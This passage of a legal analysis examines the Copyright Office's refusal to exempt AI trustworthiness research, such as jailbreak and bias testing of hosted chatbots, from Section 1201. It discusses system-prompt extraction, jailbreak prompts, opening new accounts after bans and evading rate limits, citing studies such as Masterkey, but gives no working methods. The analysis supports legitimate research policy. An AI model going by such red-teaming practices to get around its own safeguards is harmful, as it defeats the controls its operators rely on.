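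It is also unclear whether copyright protects the system prompt. NTIA said only that it "could be" a protected work. A single sentence telling a chatbot to be helpful is probably too short and commonplace to qualify, while several pages of detailed instructions are much more likely to qualify. The supporters had not developed the point. Geiger's list of works did not include system prompts, and when Li asked whether one would count as part of the computer program, nobody answered him directly.

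The Register's analysis is still weakest on system prompts, and a company that sued over the extraction of a long one would have a respectable argument. But NTIA used this point to recommend an exemption for AI trustworthiness research in general. If reading system prompts was the only activity in the record that Section 1201 covered, the natural remedy was an exemption for that activity alone.

### The clarification that the supporters received

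The supporters had asked the Office for an answer even if it went against them. In March 2024, HPC requested an "affirmative declaration" that the barriers were not access controls, if that was the Office's view. Geiger said at the hearing that it would be "an excellent thing" for the opponents and the Office to put such a view in writing, and he and the academics repeated the request in August.

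NTIA supported them and explained why the Office would have to settle the matter itself. People who want an exemption have to argue that the ban covers what they do, even when they doubt it. Copyright owners may be reluctant to say it does not, because that would narrow their own protection. If the Office then says only that the supporters failed to prove their case, researchers still do not know whether they can go ahead.

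The Register examined each barrier over about eight pages. She also said that an exemption might do harm by implying that people outside it were breaking the law when they probably were not. If researchers needed an exemption to open a second account, for instance, a journalist or an ordinary customer who did the same would appear to be violating Section 1201.

Geiger and Tanvi Chopra, writing for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, told AI red teamers that they had "cause to celebrate". They said the Office had clarified that three common practices do not by themselves violate Section 1201: using jailbreak prompts, opening new accounts after a ban and getting around rate limits. Researchers threatened with a lawsuit under the section may now have grounds to call the threat "bogus", they wrote. The bad news, they added, was that researchers still had no exemption.

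Their summary is firmer than the Register's wording. She was definite about new accounts, but she wrote that circumvention was "unlikely" or did not "appear" to be involved in changing network addresses and using jailbreak prompts. She tied those findings to the record before her. An AI company could give a court better evidence, for example that a particular safeguard protects a particular program.

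An exemption would have lifted the ban for the researchers it covered. The Register recommended denying one, so a defendant can only cite her reasoning, and the court would be free to disagree with it. NTIA had pointed out that people in this position could still face a claim under Section 1201.

The analysis does not help researchers who have to break encryption. Geiger and Chopra warned that Section 1201 probably still prohibits this for purposes other than security, and that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act may also apply. Someone running Ayers's test on a Blu-ray player would therefore still risk liability if the test required breaking the disc's encryption.

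## Whether Section 1201 or the AI companies' own control held research back

Even if opening a second account did violate Section 1201, the supporters still had to show that the law kept researchers from their work. The opponents argued that the real barrier was the terms of service, which an AI company writes and enforces by closing accounts. An exemption would not have changed the terms or stopped the closures, as Geiger had accepted at the hearing.

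The Register sided with the opponents and recommended denying the exemption as "unnecessary". Her test, according to the U.S. Copyright Office, was whether researchers could lawfully access the models and components they needed "but for" the ban. She found that the supporters had not shown this, for two reasons. The ban probably did not apply to the research, and a company can keep outsiders from studying its hosted AI system regardless of Section 1201. The second reason would hold even if a court disagreed with her about the first.

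### What the companies control

HPC had said that a company that catches a researcher breaking its terms can block the person's email address, network address and credit card, or stop accepting input from automated tools. The Joint Academic Researchers added problems that can arise even when the company doesn't know anyone is studying it. A company may limit how much extra use a customer can buy, change or retire a model in the middle of a study, or stop releasing the numerical scores used to select a model's next word. Researchers also may not know which model they are testing.

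An exemption from Section 1201 would not solve any of these problems. The Register also found support for her view in the researchers' own writing. The academics had told the Office that the risk of losing an account "by itself may dissuade researchers", and she italicized "by itself". The academics and HPC had both cited *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, in which Longpre and colleagues concede that legal safe harbors "still do not prevent account suspensions".

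The Register read too much into that concession. Longpre and colleagues wrote that legal protection is not enough. They did not say that it would make no difference. A but-for test disadvantages people who face two obstacles. If either obstacle would have stopped them on its own, removing only one changes nothing, so neither counts as the cause.

NTIA similarly argued that the existence of a user agreement "does not defeat a finding of adverse effects", because breaking an agreement may carry a lower penalty than violating Section 1201. A researcher might be willing to lose an account but not to face a claim for up to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, so an exemption could change that person's decision. NTIA added that the Register had accepted in 2021 that another legal barrier does not cancel the harm from Section 1201. The security research exemption fits this view, since the Office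 renews it even though it includes a warning that researchers may still be liable under other laws.

NTIA's argument was stronger in principle. However, it could help the exemption's supporters only if they could point to researchers who would have risked a ban but held back because of Section 1201.

### The evidence of deterred research

The clearest example of a study that researchers had to cut back was *Masterkey*, in which Gelei Deng and colleagues examined how well popular chatbots resist jailbreak prompts. They left Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, out of their main study because Baidu had optimised it for Chinese rather than English, and because Baidu suspended their accounts after repeated attempts, which made extensive trials infeasible. They ran a smaller experiment on Ernie instead and wrote that rate limits and the risk of suspension had restricted it.

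The Register accepted this as some evidence that account controls and rate limits hamper AI trustworthiness research. It was not evidence about the effect of the ban on circumvention, because Deng and colleagues did not report that they could have got around Baidu's controls but held back for fear of Section 1201 or any other law. They also tested systems from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google without reporting any trouble.

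Marcus and Southen's work on Midjourney came closer to what the supporters needed. After Southen first reported his results, Midjourney banned him and added a warning to its terms of service that users who tried to violate other people's intellectual property rights could face "legal action or a permanent ban from the Service". Southen opened two more accounts to finish the project, but Midjourney banned those too and kept the subscription fees.

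The Register concluded from this episode that the bans had not prevented the research, and that the article did not report that opening new accounts had cost much time or money. Longpre and colleagues had written elsewhere that suspensions without refunds quickly add up to hundreds of dollars and that replacing an account is "not trivial". The Register wanted to know how those sums compared with a typical research budget and what "not trivial" meant in practice. That was a demanding response to people who had lost money, though they had lost it to account bans rather than legal claims.

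Her other conclusion weakened the supporters' case more. Southen had done what HPC said might violate Section 1201, and had published an article describing it. Nothing in the record showed that Midjourney had threatened him with a Section 1201 claim. The new warning mentioned legal action, but it went to all users and did not mention circumvention or opening new accounts.

The record also contained plenty of research on hosted AI systems that had gone ahead without apparent difficulty. Andy Zou and colleagues studied weaknesses in the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude 2 and Bard. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's platform to test whether fine-tuning by customers weakens a model's safety training. The studies by Shen and Kang that HPC had cited also tested OpenAI's models. These examples show that neither the terms of service nor Section 1201 had stopped research altogether. They are weak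 evidence of how much research the two prevented, since published papers come from people who were able to finish their work.

More than 350 people had signed an open letter asking AI companies to change their policies to protect independent research on their systems. The signatories saw a problem, but their focus on company policies fits the Register's explanation better than HPC's.

The remaining claim was that fear of Section 1201 had a general chilling effect. HPC cited the safe harbor paper to support it, but the Register found that Longpre and colleagues had not named any study that researchers had dropped or avoided because of the section. The paper instead noted that security researchers had needed their own exemption, that OpenAI had tried to get a *New York Times* lawsuit dismissed by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model was hacking, and that someone had petitioned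 for an exemption for research on AI bias.

The Register found none of this evidence relevant. Security researchers had made their case about different work and on a different record. She looked up OpenAI's court filing and found no clear link between its hacking allegation and Section 1201. The petition couldn't count as supporting evidence because it was the request under review.

The Register was plainly right that the petition itself was not evidence of a need for the exemption, since otherwise anyone could prove the need for one by asking. The OpenAI allegation deserves a little more weight than she gave it, because a leading AI company had described somebody's testing of its model as hacking, and a cautious university lawyer might well take note. But that lawyer would probably think first of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which the exemption would not have protected anyone from.

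### How much proof a chilling effect needs

Because abandoned research leaves little trace, the Register wrote that supporters did not necessarily have to produce examples of threatened lawsuits or cease-and-desist letters. But she found the lack of any concrete example "significant" because she doubted that a company would bring a Section 1201 claim over this research, or win if it did. Without examples, she wanted an objective basis for the fear of such claims.

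It is generally reasonable to ask for better proof that people feared a lawsuit if the lawsuit looks unlikely to succeed. But researchers could not read the Register's doubts until October 2024. Before then, they had little guidance on how a statute that forbids people to "avoid" or "bypass" an access control applied to a chatbot. NTIA thought this ambiguity alone placed "meaningful burdens on research of public significance".

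Yet researchers can document a decision not to do something by describing the project they gave up and explaining why, and a lawyer who advised against it may have done so in writing. The Joint Academic Researchers, several of whom had helped write the safe harbor paper, were well placed to report a project that Section 1201 had stopped. NTIA credited academics' statements that Section 1201 had a chilling effect apart from the risk of suspension. The Register called the same statements vague because they included no specific examples, and on this record her reading was stronger.

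Technology companies have since sued people under Section 1201 for automatically collecting data from their services. According to Techdirt's *dmca 1201* coverage, Reddit sued the search-data company SerpAPI, the AI search company Perplexity and others in autumn 2025 over content taken from Google's search results. Google sued over the scraping of those results later that year. A judge dismissed Google's case in July 2026 but allowed the company to refile.

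The dispute was about search results, and the defendants were not researchers testing a chatbot for bias. Still, the cases make the fear seem more plausible than it did in 2024, because Google, which also runs hosted AI systems, argued that unwelcome automated access was circumvention. The dismissal is somewhat reassuring for researchers, but they would have to pay for a defence even if the claim against them failed.

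### The five statutory factors

The Register also had to weigh the five factors in the statute. The first three concern access to works and the ban's effect on uses such as teaching and research. She counted these three against the exemption because it would not meaningfully increase access to any work.

The Register of Copyrights found that the fourth factor, market effect, was neutral, partly because she saw no sign that owners of hosted systems had used Section 1201 to deter this kind of research.

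Under the fifth factor, she worried that granting an exemption "without greater evidence of causation" would imply that other people's lawful conduct was illegal. If Section 1201 really had been blocking the research, that implication would have been correct and an exemption would have been the proper remedy.

The factors therefore added little to the decision, because nearly all of her reasoning on them followed from her earlier findings about the scope of the law and the cause of the researchers' difficulties. Someone who rejected those findings, as NTIA partly did, would have reason to weigh most of the factors differently.

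### NTIA's fallback

NTIA also asked the Office to interpret the existing security research exemption to cover "at least some aspects" of AI trustworthiness research, in case the Register refused a new exemption. NTIA suggested that a system's biased, discriminatory or infringing output might itself be a "security flaw or vulnerability" under that exemption, and that correcting it would improve the system's "security or safety".

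This reading has some support in the wording, especially the word "safety", but it fits much of the research poorly. A chatbot that gives worse career advice to women has a serious defect, but few engineers would call it a security vulnerability.

The Register declined for three reasons:

- Nobody had asked to expand the security research exemption, as the rulemaking process requires. People who want to change the wording of an existing exemption have to file a petition for a new one.
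- The supporters might not have met the burden of proof, because the existing exemption and the proposed one covered distinct uses.
- The security research exemption applies only if researchers lawfully acquired the device or have permission from the system's owner or operator, so a broader reading would probably not have solved the problem they described.

The first reason does not fully answer NTIA, which had asked for the existing wording to be interpreted, not changed. HackerOne had also asked in 2023 for a statement of how far the exemption already protected AI research. The third reason is much stronger because the researchers in the record worked mostly on other people's servers without permission. They would have failed that condition even if the Office had agreed that bias was a security flaw.

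Her refusal left some doubt about researchers who do have permission, or who run a model on their own equipment. By calling the uses "distinct", she suggested that the security research exemption does not cover tests for bias. But she did not rule on that question or address cases in which a single test covers both security flaws and harmful output.

### The invitation to return

The Office presented the result as a matter of law and evidence, writing that a denial "is not based on a policy determination" about the benefits or merits of the activity. It added that Congress could address some of the underlying concerns by creating permanent exemptions, and that petitioners could return with more evidence in the next triennial rulemaking. These remarks applied to every request it denied that year. Its examples of permanent exemptions it had previously urged were for repair and for access by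 people with disabilities, so it was not specifically recommending that Congress protect AI research.

The next rulemaking opened on 9 June 2026, with petitions due by 24 August, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). On 28 October the Office issued its notice of proposed rulemaking, sorting requests for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes. Supporters' evidence is due on 7 December 2026, opponents' comments on 22 February 2027 and replies on 22 March. Renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030.

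Gayed (2026) reports in *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, an article for investors, that the Office received 25 petitions for new or expanded exemptions. The classes he names include captioning, disc playback, smart TVs, video games and repair. None of these concerns AI trustworthiness research, but he does not list all ten classes.

The Office intends to renew the security research exemption in its current form, which would keep both the "security flaw or vulnerability" wording and the permission requirement until 2030 unless one of the new classes changes them. According to Gayed, the Office also confirmed in the notice that the exemptions for text and data mining allow researchers at nonprofit institutions to break access controls to compile training data for AI models. An academic can therefore rely on those exemptions, within their limits, to build a model,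 but not to test someone else's chatbot for bias.

The same notice shows what kind of evidence can influence the Office. The Office took the exemption for repairing medical devices off the fast track for renewal after opponents objected. One opponent, the trade association AdvaMed, had filed sworn declarations from device executives about how manufacturers license and protect their servicing software. Trimedx, a repair company that supported the exemption, described a case in which it could not get the software keys it needed and had to choose between the manufacturer's expensive service and leaving the device inoperable. The supporters of Class 4 had offered nothing that specific about Section 1201.

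State lawmakers have been writing rules for AI developers, but these rules do not necessarily protect the people who test AI systems. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examined ten state bills on the most advanced AI models and found that none had a safe harbor for AI-assisted security research. It covered researchers who use AI as a tool rather than those who study AI systems for bias.

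HackerOne has since tried to get protection from the companies themselves. In January 2026 it introduced a voluntary framework meant to give legal clarity to outside researchers, including those who study safety and other "unexpected" behaviour in AI systems (Johnson, 2026, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*). Company commitments could in principle go further than an exemption, since a company can promise not to suspend a researcher's account as well as not to sue. But a voluntary framework can help only researchers who study adopting companies' systems.
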